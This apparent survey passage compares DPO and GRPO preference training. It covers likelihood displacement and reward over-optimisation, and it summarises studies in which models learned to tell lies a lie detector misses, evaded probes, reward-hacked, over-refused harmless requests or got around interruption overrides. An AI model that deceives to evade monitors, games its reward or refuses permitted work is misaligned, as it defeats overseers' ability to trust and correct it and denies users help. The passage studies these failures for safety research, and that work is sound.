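Each sum adds up the model's internal representations at every token of an answer, and the dot means multiplying the two sums entry by entry and totaling the results. Pairs with more similar answers score higher. Calculating the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. The researchers then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with different scores for each group. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the group with the lowest scores. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

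In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an imitation term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though refusal rates ended up lower than with filtering.

The opposite failure can also occur. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on a public dataset of safety preferences. DPO made the models much safer, but they refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. In one of the models, Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the probabilities of the chosen answers and found that they fell sharply. The experiment doesn't show that this displacement caused the excess refusals.

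### Making the loss detect displacement

One remedy is to add a term that distinguishes outcome A from outcome B. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, penalises each answer separately when its probability moves away from the reference:

penalty = log cosh(½ × change in log-probability), added over both answers

The penalty is 6.1 in outcome A, where the changes are +5 and −10, and 11.1 in outcome B, where they are −5 and −20. It also discourages large gains for the chosen answer, so it limits drift in general, not just displacement. In the paper's tests, Suan came close to DPO's safety with fewer unnecessary refusals.

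Such a term is needed even though the objective behind DPO already has a KL penalty. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the same loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. A policy can then move probability to any other answer without penalty. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solutions cut the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer to at most 37% of its reference value.

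Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a different measure of distance without this property. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, β is no longer constant. When an answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference. They report less displacement than under DPO and competitive quality when summarising Reddit posts.

Imitation terms are simpler, and they also work in larger training recipes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a version of DPO with an imitation term and a length adjustment, and found that the usual fall in the probability of chosen answers was largely absent. The study didn't train a model without the term, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the term prevented.

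### Over-optimisation since 2024

By 2024, researchers had seen that models trained with direct preference methods also got worse when trained too much. This was puzzling because these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was small, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted a model's win rate, so developers couldn't use them to decide when to stop training.

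They traced the problem to the fact that many policies fit the same data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers have equal probabilities. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the unrated answer 98%.

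The 2024 experiments also suggest that some fall in the probability of chosen answers is normal. Developers usually train the reference model to imitate those answers first, so almost any later change makes them less likely on average. Win rates improved as the probability began to fall and declined only after it had fallen further.

Later work has mostly tried to delay the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reweight the fixed examples to correct for the difference between the dataset's answers and those the current policy would write. They report that this helps most when the KL restraint is weak. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses long and repetitive answers, a visible symptom of the decline, by restricting how training can change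 the network's weights.

Standard DPO still has the problem. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, its output quality collapsed at β = 0.01, and raising β did not reliably keep the model closer to the reference. The damage can be worse in mathematics and reasoning. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) explains, only a few answers to such problems are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

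### Explicit and implicit rewards trained on the same pairs

An implicit reward can also serve as a reward model, for instance to rank answers written by another system. Several studies had found that implicit rewards rank new answers less accurately than explicit reward models do. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigated the reason by training both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so that only the calculation of the score differed. The explicit model computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal representation of the whole answer.

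One suspected cause was that an implicit reward model has to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing them is often harder. An experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the language model behind the implicit reward never generated a correct route.

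This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, a reward margin of 1 means that training has made an answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to its rival. If the reference model would find a correct route once in a trillion attempts, a model trained to that margin might still find one only once in 45 million. The implicit reward can't conflict with the policy in the way that the CoinRun agent's critic did, because it is computed from the policy's own probabilities. But an auditor who sees high scores for good answers still doesn't know whether the model will give them.

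Razin and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that the two kinds of reward generalise differently. An explicit reward model computes its score from internal representations that largely encode meaning, so training that raises the score for "I agree" tends to raise the score for "That's right" too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position add up to 1, so making one token more likely takes probability from others, including synonyms. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

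In a controlled test, the researchers trained both explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four handwritten answers of each type. Both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The implicit models therefore almost always ranked disagreement above agreement for these wordings.

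The effect was smaller on real preference data. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
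| Mathematics | Mathematics from another test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The translations were into French and Spanish. Explicit reward models did better whenever the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, implicit rewards were as good or better, although after training on mathematics both kinds did little better than guessing. Razin and colleagues have no explanation yet for the advantage of almost 10 points on mathematics and code.

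Before training the policy, a team using DPO could train an explicit reward model on the same pairs to see what a model would learn from them. This might reveal problems in the data, but given these results, the reward model could rank paraphrases correctly when the DPO-trained model would rank them the wrong way round.

For the *RMGAP* benchmark, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four equally correct answers in different styles to each of 1,097 prompts. They then rewrote each prompt so that only one answer suited it, for example by asking for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Tülu 3's released 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the suitable answer higher in 62.7% of pairs and highest of all four 39.3% of the time. The figures for the implicit reward of Tülu 3's released DPO model were 55.4% and 31.1%, and guessing would give 50% and 25%.

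The gap is in the same direction as in the controlled comparison on chat data, but it is weaker evidence because the two Tülu models share a base model but differ in their training data. The result is also little evidence of how well the DPO model writes, which is what its developers trained it to do.

### What developers lose and gain without a separate reward model

| Task | With a separate reward model | With offline DPO |
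|---|---|---|
| Test the reward before training the policy | Yes | No, it doesn't exist yet |
| Correct the reward | Retrain the reward model alone | Change the pairs and retrain the policy |
| Combine several rewards | Combine the scores | Settle on one choice per pair |
| Penalise new outputs | Subtract from the score | No |
| Read every training answer in advance | No | Yes |
| Score single tokens | By scoring partial answers | Directly |

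Two safety training methods show how combining rewards can differ. Safe-RLHF, as Cherednichenko and Klypa describe it, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while limiting harm. SafeDPO has to build the same trade-off into the preference pairs. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It also requires a larger margin when only one answer is safe.

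If an overseer later discovers that nobody counted dangerous medical advice as harmful, developers using Safe-RLHF can retrain the harm model, test it and apply it to the policy's current outputs. Developers using SafeDPO have to relabel the pairs and retrain the policy, which helps only if some pairs contain such advice. DPO also can't learn from a rating of a single answer, whereas *GIFT* (2025) points out that a reward model can score answers to any prompt.

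Testing a reward model in advance also has limits. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Long answers and confident answers both tend to score well, and once the penalty lowered the reward for length, training pushed harder on confidence.

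Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that fixes a problem in the reward from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference shows up only in the answers a policy produces when it optimises the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published corrections, covering both reward models and direct methods, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out that the problem had moved.

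That test takes less work with a separate reward model, because developers can run it before any further training. They sample many answers from the existing policy, keep the ones the reward model scores highest and check them for new faults. With DPO, they have to train the policy first, then sample its answers and calculate the implicit rewards, which show which answers training made more or less likely. In outcome B, this might reveal which answers became more likely as the chosen one became less likely.

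In return, DPO gives an overseer a fixed dataset, and changing the data can matter more than changing the algorithm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten models to translate questions into database queries. DPO lowered the accuracy of six of them. Tuning its settings, adding an imitation term or switching to a related method gained less than 1.5 percentage points. The original data contained only the final queries. When the researchers added step-by-step reasoning written by another model, DPO improved all ten models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the gain from DPO rose from 0.2 to 4.5 points. Reward hacking also decreased, and the implicit reward distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably.

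The implicit reward can also be split by token, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In outcome A, the rejected answer lost 10 units of log-probability and has an implicit reward of −1. If a wrong date in the answer accounts for 8 of those units, the date scores −0.8. An overseer can see that training made the date less likely, but not whether this happened because the date was wrong. Displacement can also give low scores to the tokens of a good answer.

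None of these checks can act during DPO training itself. A lie detector, for example, can help decide which answer in a pair counts as better, but it can't penalise a new lie.

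## The same lie detector under DPO and GRPO

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector only to help label the better answer in each pair, then trained models on those labels with DPO and with GRPO. The DPO models mostly told the truth, but the GRPO models did so only if the detector caught most lies or the KL penalty was strong.

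### How the detector labelled the data

The experiment models a developer with two kinds of rater. Expensive raters recognise lies, while cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them. The developer pays expensive raters to label a small sample and trains a lie detector on it. Cheap raters get the remaining answers, but an expensive rater reviews any that the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave call this arrangement SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors.

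The dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer written by commercial language models. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation. In one example, an assistant's internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer says no.

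The researchers used 5% of the examples to build the detector, 90% for preference training and 5% for testing. The detector is a probe that reads activations from the middle layer of the original model. A threshold that catches more lies also flags more truthful answers by mistake. At a setting meant to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, the detector caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. Every flag leads to an expensive review, so a developer has a financial reason to accept a lower catch rate.

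A fixed rule simulated the raters, giving 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. The standard preference formula turned these scores into labels. An undetected lie is preferred to the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. A detected lie should be preferred to the truth with probability σ(−1 − 1), or about 12%, but the paper states 5%. That figure would require a gap of about 3 points, which is the gap between an undetected lie and a detected one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also from FAR.AI, uses the same scores and gives 12%.

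### When lying pays

Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share t of its lies. Its average score is

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

The truth always scores 1, so lying indiscriminately scores higher on average only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a catch rate of 70%, it averages −0.1. But a model that tells only lies the detector misses scores 2 at any catch rate. So if a model trained against a detector that catches 70% of lies ends up lying most of the time, it has probably learned which lies the detector misses.

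The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The third and fourth columns follow from the scores.

| Algorithm | Lies caught in labelling | Average score of indiscriminate lying | Labels that favour the lie | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

The second GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers, although only 38% of the labels favoured lies and lying indiscriminately would have earned less reward than telling the truth. Nearly all its lies scored below the detector threshold used in training. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them but would have raised more false alarms.

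Under GRPO, lying rose abruptly as the catch rate fell. Cundy and Gleave report that GRPO models were mostly honest at catch rates above 90% but lied in more than 85% of answers at rates below about 75%. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the change at about 70%. Under DPO, lying rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates.

The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in 22% of its answers before this training, often because the conversation said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie. A rate under 25% therefore isn't necessarily an improvement. DPO kept the model from lying habitually, but did not reliably make it more honest than it had been.

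### The KL penalty

The reference model had learned to imitate the preferred answers and did not lie often, so the KL penalty pulled the GRPO model towards honesty. With the 68% detector, lying fell towards zero as the penalty's weight, β, increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values the answers also became repetitive and unnatural.

With the 91% detector, β made much less difference. The penalty alone can't explain why those models were honest, because at the default β of 0.1, one extra point of reward again multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000. If the reward had matched the designers' scores, the best policy would still have lied unless the reference model almost never produced an undetected lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn from. Among 58,500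 pairs, the 91% detector misses about 5,300 lies, while the 68% detector misses about 18,700.

DPO models lied in under 10% of answers at every β, which the researchers take as evidence that DPO doesn't depend on this restraint. But they ran that test only with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and with that detector β mattered little for GRPO too. They did not test whether a small β is also safe for DPO with a weaker detector.

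### Why GRPO finds the lies that pass

In this experiment, GRPO sampled eight answers to each question. Suppose six answers are truthful, one is a lie that the detector would catch and one is a lie it would miss. If the reward model reproduces the designers' scores, each truthful answer has an advantage of 0.16, the caught lie has −2.40 and the missed lie has 1.44. The update makes the missed lie much more likely. In the next round, more of the samples resemble it, and GRPO can compare variations on it.

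In DolusChat, every pair contains one truth and one lie, so DPO never compares two lies in answer to the same question. To learn which lies get past the detector, it would have to find what the preferred lies have in common across thousands of unrelated questions. Cundy and Gleave think this is why DPO mainly picked up how often the labels favoured lies, while GRPO learned to produce lies that the detector missed. Like GRPO, the evolution strategy whose policy behaved honestly only under inspection learned by trial and error.

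An experiment with a stronger reward model supports this explanation. This reward model learned the designers' scores directly instead of inferring them from pairs, and GRPO then needed a catch rate of about 75%, up from 60%, before its models became honest. When the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the trained policy's lying rose from about 25% to 90%. The researchers doubt that the reward model's improvement alone explains this increase. Repeated sampling could explain it, since GRPO needs only some of the sampled lies to score highly and can then train the policy to produce them more often.

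The experiment doesn't isolate exploration, however, because the DPO version also had an imitation term and no reward model to exploit. Cundy and Gleave compared only offline DPO with GRPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the DPO loss does not depend on how the answers were generated, so online DPO with the same detector could separate these causes. If exploration is responsible, a model trained that way should start to lie too.

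A developer who gives up exploration so that the model can't discover lies the detector misses may also keep it from discovering better proofs. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that exploration is what makes GRPO and related methods effective on tasks with checkable answers.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used only the DolusChat dataset, which has no measure of answer quality beyond truthfulness, so the results can't show how much DPO reduces usefulness. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and had already been through safety training, and the main comparison used the 8-billion-parameter model. Real raters would choose less consistently than the fixed rule, and a detector used in practice would encounter answers unlike those it was trained on.

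Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, which makes the detector look less useful than it might be. It triggers so many expensive reviews that spending the same budget on random checks would also make lying unprofitable. The detector helps more when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of lies with a 5% false-alarm rate. With the same number of reviews, an indiscriminate lie would average about 1.5 points under random checks and −0.4 under the detector.

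Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90%, an off-policy algorithm and strong regularization toward an honest reference model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Raising the catch rate can conflict with the budget because it produces more false alarms.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the on-policy half of the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model. They did not train any models with DPO, so the evidence for a difference between the algorithms still comes from the 2025 experiment.

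With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The share could have risen with model size instead. At catch rates up to 80%, larger reward models were better at scoring undetected lies above the truth, which pushes a policy towards lying. But larger reference models lied less to begin with, and the KL limit kept the trained policies close to them.

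The favourable trend may therefore depend on the limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose a KL divergence of 0.15, which is twice the figure reported for one published training recipe but may be lower than in very aggressive training. Developers who switch the penalty off, as many do for reasoning models, can't assume the trend will hold.

A high catch rate is also harder to achieve on unfamiliar data. At high catch rates, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. Detectors trained on another deception dataset, MASK, flagged over 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers at a catch rate of 90%. Training with these detectors still produced fairly honest models, but it required much more reviewing.

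A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, avoids that cost by giving every flagged answer a score of −1 without a review. In preliminary tests in 2025, lying increased again when the catch rate rose above 90%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model information about the detector. The larger study did not find this increase. At catch rates of 90% or more, 10% to 20% of answers were undetected lies, about the same share as with expensive reviews, and false-alarm rates of up to about 50% did not make the results worse.

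In all these experiments, the detector affects only the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who put a deception probe directly into the reward during reinforcement learning. Models could learn to evade that probe too, but a strong enough KL penalty or enough weight on the probe's score prevented this.

### Detectors that change with the model

The detector in the GRPO experiment stayed fixed while the model learned. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests what happens when the detector changes too. At each step, the model writes new answers, probes score its activations, and training passes the gradient of those scores back through the model. A KL term limits how much the model changes on ordinary requests. In one version the probes stay fixed, and in another the researchers keep training them on the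 current model's activations, using the same labelled examples each time.

The training loss fell to zero against fixed probes, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probes were updated. In a separate test of honesty, Qwen3-14B's MASK score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little loss of general ability. New probes trained afterwards could still distinguish honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly.

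Training on a model's own answers therefore doesn't always teach it to evade a detector. But the result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, because this method follows a gradient, while GRPO samples answers to see which ones score well. The gradient-based method also has a side effect that may not show up in a harmfulness score. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often changed the subject or produced disrupted text instead. The honesty-trained model stayed coherent.

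The same study compared DPO with its own method, training against updated probes, on Mistral 7B. The study's method balanced safety and ability better when data were scarce, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs. So even if DPO is less likely to teach a model to evade the detector, it isn't necessarily the most effective way to use a small set of labels.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used an intermediate setup. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers a probe scored as least and most toxic became a pair for DPO. The model wrote the answers itself, but the dataset was fixed before training, so the model got no feedback from the probe on new answers as it trained.

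Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs. Separate probes could still recognise toxicity after training. They scored 0.938, compared with 0.866 after training with the classifier, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve whatever distinguishes the two answers in a pair. Each result comes from a single training run, and toxicity is easy to see in the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about lies.

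### Hybrid training on refusals

If offline pairs keep a model from exploiting its feedback and fresh samples help it explore, a developer might want both. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, combined them in a single loss:

hybrid loss = ½ × loss on fixed preference pairs + ½ × loss on newly sampled answers

The models are base versions of Qwen2.5 trained to refuse harmful requests. The overall score in the table averages robustness, such as resistance to attacks, with general ability. Three rows cover six versions of a method, which differ in how they measure the distance between good and bad answers.

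| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.8 | 38.2 |
| Modified GRPO, six versions | 26.8–35.0 | 37.0–54.6 |
| DPO | 30.3 | 42.7 |
| Other direct methods, six versions | 40.7–57.1 | 51.2–66.1 |
| Hybrid, six versions | 41.2–55.4 | 53.3–66.3 |

Each hybrid did better than the matching version of modified GRPO at both model sizes. The fixed pairs therefore helped, but the evidence that new samples helped is weaker. The hybrid beat the matching direct method in four of six cases at 7 billion parameters, but in only two of six at 1.5 billion. The best hybrid and the best direct method were almost tied on the larger model.

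GRPO's low scores partly reflect reward hacking. When asked how recycling could reduce the user's carbon footprint, the smaller model refused on the grounds of human rights, while the matching hybrid answered the question. GRPO training did not make models reliably safe, even though it made them refuse too much. On the larger model, one kind of automated attack succeeded 62% of the time after GRPO and 37% after DPO, though DPO did worse on another set of attacks.

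This comparison is less controlled than the lie-detector experiment. The direct methods learned from pairs written for refusal training, while GRPO used a reward model trained on general judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO may have done badly because that reward model was poorly suited to the task, not because of the algorithm itself. Training a reward model on the refusal pairs and using it for GRPO would have separated the two explanations.

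### Online training after DPO

Developers often use DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards, as in Tülu 3, so a model that DPO has kept honest will then start exploring. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that cautious offline training can even make later reward hacking worse.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, the highest being the most cautious. They then trained each version online against three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward had risen more than accuracy since the start of online training. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

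These figures are weak evidence. They come from only three settings, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The gap between reward and accuracy was usually negative, meaning accuracy had risen more than reward. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula produces numbers of that size if the first accuracy measurement is zero, because it then divides by roughly 0.0000001. That run may have scored well on the damage measure only because of this division.

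The proposed cause also has little support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a higher β makes the model's answers less varied before online training begins, which leaves it fewer ways to improve honestly. But the variety was almost the same in all three models, and the paper's own proof implies that a higher β should increase it. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on β, so the experiment changed two things at once. It also had no run that skipped DPO, so it can't show whether offline training made the hacking worse.

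The lie-detector experiment is better evidence for a more modest concern, that a model that starts out honest may not stay honest once it can explore. Before running GRPO, Cundy and Gleave trained a model offline to imitate the preferred answers, and that model rarely lied. With a weak detector, GRPO still produced models that lied in most of their answers, except where the KL penalty was strong enough to keep them close to the honest starting model. Nobody has yet run the closest test for current training recipes, which would apply DPO with a lie detector and then GRPO with the same one.

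## Whether safety should influence the choice of algorithm

A developer who labels training data with a lie detector has a safety reason to prefer DPO to GRPO, because DPO seems less likely to teach the model which lies the detector misses. Whether that reason should decide the choice depends on how much performance the developer would lose, and on whether a better reward or better data would give the same protection.

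### Arguments for choosing on safety grounds

Langlois and Everitt make the most direct claim, that developers can choose an algorithm that keeps agents from learning to get around interruptions and constraints. Their comparison is unusually well controlled, because every algorithm faced the same environment, reward and overrides. But the algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, so a developer would have to know in advance which danger matters more.

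For language models, the advice is also hard to follow. The algorithms that ignored overrides were value-based, and such methods have worked poorly on text. According to *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), Snell and colleagues used Q-learning in 2023 to train a value estimate for a language model, and the model became unstable when it chose its words from those estimates. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms, including a Deep Q-Network, in more than 3,500 training runs. None of the five it lists as consistently best is value-based. The argument from overrides is therefore strongest for robots and game-playing agents.

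Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy training when a lie detector helps label the data. They don't claim this removes the incentive to lie. They think training against a monitor is generally unwise, but expect developers to do it anyway because it saves on expensive reviews.

Some writers on AI safety forums go further and blame online learning for most reward hacking. They point to offline reinforcement learning in simulated robots, which often produces sensible behaviour even when the reward is wrong. Many offline algorithms assign low values to actions missing from the data, so the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour. Critics reply that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar won't acquire the new abilities that developers want. Defenders answer that a simulated hopping robot learned to hop continuously from recordings in which it often fell over, though this is only a small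 step beyond the data. The argument for offline learning also fits DPO badly, because DPO's loss lets probability move to answers that nobody has rated.

A related argument favours filtering over reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally likely answers with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, plus one worthless answer that scores 1,000 because of a flaw in the reward model. A developer who keeps only answers that score above 9.9 gets about 1,000 ordinary answers for each worthless one. Once reinforcement learning without a KL penalty sampled the worthless answer, it would make that answer more and more likely until the model wrote little else.

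Filtering can perform well, since imitating the best of several sampled answers was among the five best algorithms in Spangher and colleagues' comparison. However, it protects less when the developer repeats it. If the developer trains the model on the answers that pass, samples again and keeps the top 1%, the worthless answer's share rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

### How much performance is at stake

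Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that on-policy algorithms consistently perform better than off-policy ones. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* measured the gap by varying how often DPO received new answers. Offline DPO used answers that the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote before training. The other versions sampled from an updated copy of the model, either every few updates or at every update. The table's first three columns give accuracy on math problems, and the last gives the length-adjusted share of chat answers that GPT-4 preferred to a comparison model's.

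| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, online DPO and GRPO were about equal, and offline DPO trailed them by 2 to 5 points, though the AMC23 figures have standard errors of about 4 to 7 points. Copying the model only every 100 updates worked just as well, with 58.9% on Math500. In chat, offline DPO trailed by much more, 22 to 30 points. Part of that gap may reflect training toward answers that automated judges prefer, since a reward model scored the training answers and another language model judged the final ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap was 17 to 22 points.

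In theory, there should be no gap between offline and online training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both have the same best policy under idealised conditions, including that the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards. The reward model learns only from the original preference pairs, so its labels for new answers add no new human judgement.

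They then trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and online DPO still beat offline DPO. Both versions used the same loss, preference pairs, starting model and number of updates. The online version sampled 25 summaries of each post and paired the best with the worst, according to a reward model trained on the original pairs. It also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for online training's advantage, and favour the one that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. On this account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and online training then searches for summaries that satisfy it. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of equal size. Almost tripling the number of prompts made little difference, which counts against the explanation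 that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the pairs came from one model, so it doesn't seem to depend on the reward model benefiting from more varied data than a policy can use.

If this explanation is right, and online training does better because it searches for outputs the reward model scores highly, the same search will find outputs the reward model scores highly by mistake. That makes it hard to keep the performance without the risk. The explanation also implies that offline training should perform nearly as well on tasks where good answers are as easy to write as to recognise, so choosing an algorithm for safety would sacrifice the least performance on those tasks.

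How much performance a developer gives up by choosing an algorithm for safety reasons also depends on the rest of the system. *Align2Speak* (2025) trained a speech synthesiser with GRPO on the prompts used for an earlier DPO version. The share of wrongly recognised characters fell from 2.68% to 0.89% with DPO and 0.56% with GRPO. With a guidance technique switched on during generation, the figures were 0.55% and 0.53%, so GRPO's advantage in clarity almost vanished, though it still reproduced the speaker's voice better.

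### Offline and off-policy methods that keep up

In some comparisons, offline training performs better than online training. *CroCo* (2026), which tunes language models across languages, compared offline and online DPO with the same reward model. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. The safer method also performed better here, but this was a side experiment in one setting.

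Offline methods may also be catching up. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found that much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO comes from the separate preference model they use. Zhang's offline method trains such a model first, then transfers what it has learned to the policy. The method performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time. Unlike ordinary DPO, it would also give an overseer a preference model to test before the policy learns from it.

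Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, argue that on-policy data are unnecessary even for reasoning models. In their algorithm, OAPL, one copy of the model generates answers while another trains on them. Each answer has a target:

β × log(trained copy's probability / generating copy's probability) = reward − V

Here V is β × log of the average of exp(reward / β) over a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 1, and one answer in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. V is then 0.36, so the correct answer should become 1.9 times as likely as it was under the copy that generated the answers, and each wrong answer 0.7 times as likely. These targets don't depend on how the trained copy has changed since, so older answers remain usable.

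OAPL did better than GRPO on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It also matched DeepCoder, a programming model trained with GRPO, while using about a third as many generated answers in training. In the programming experiments, the copy of the model that generated answers could be as many as 400 updates behind the copy being trained.

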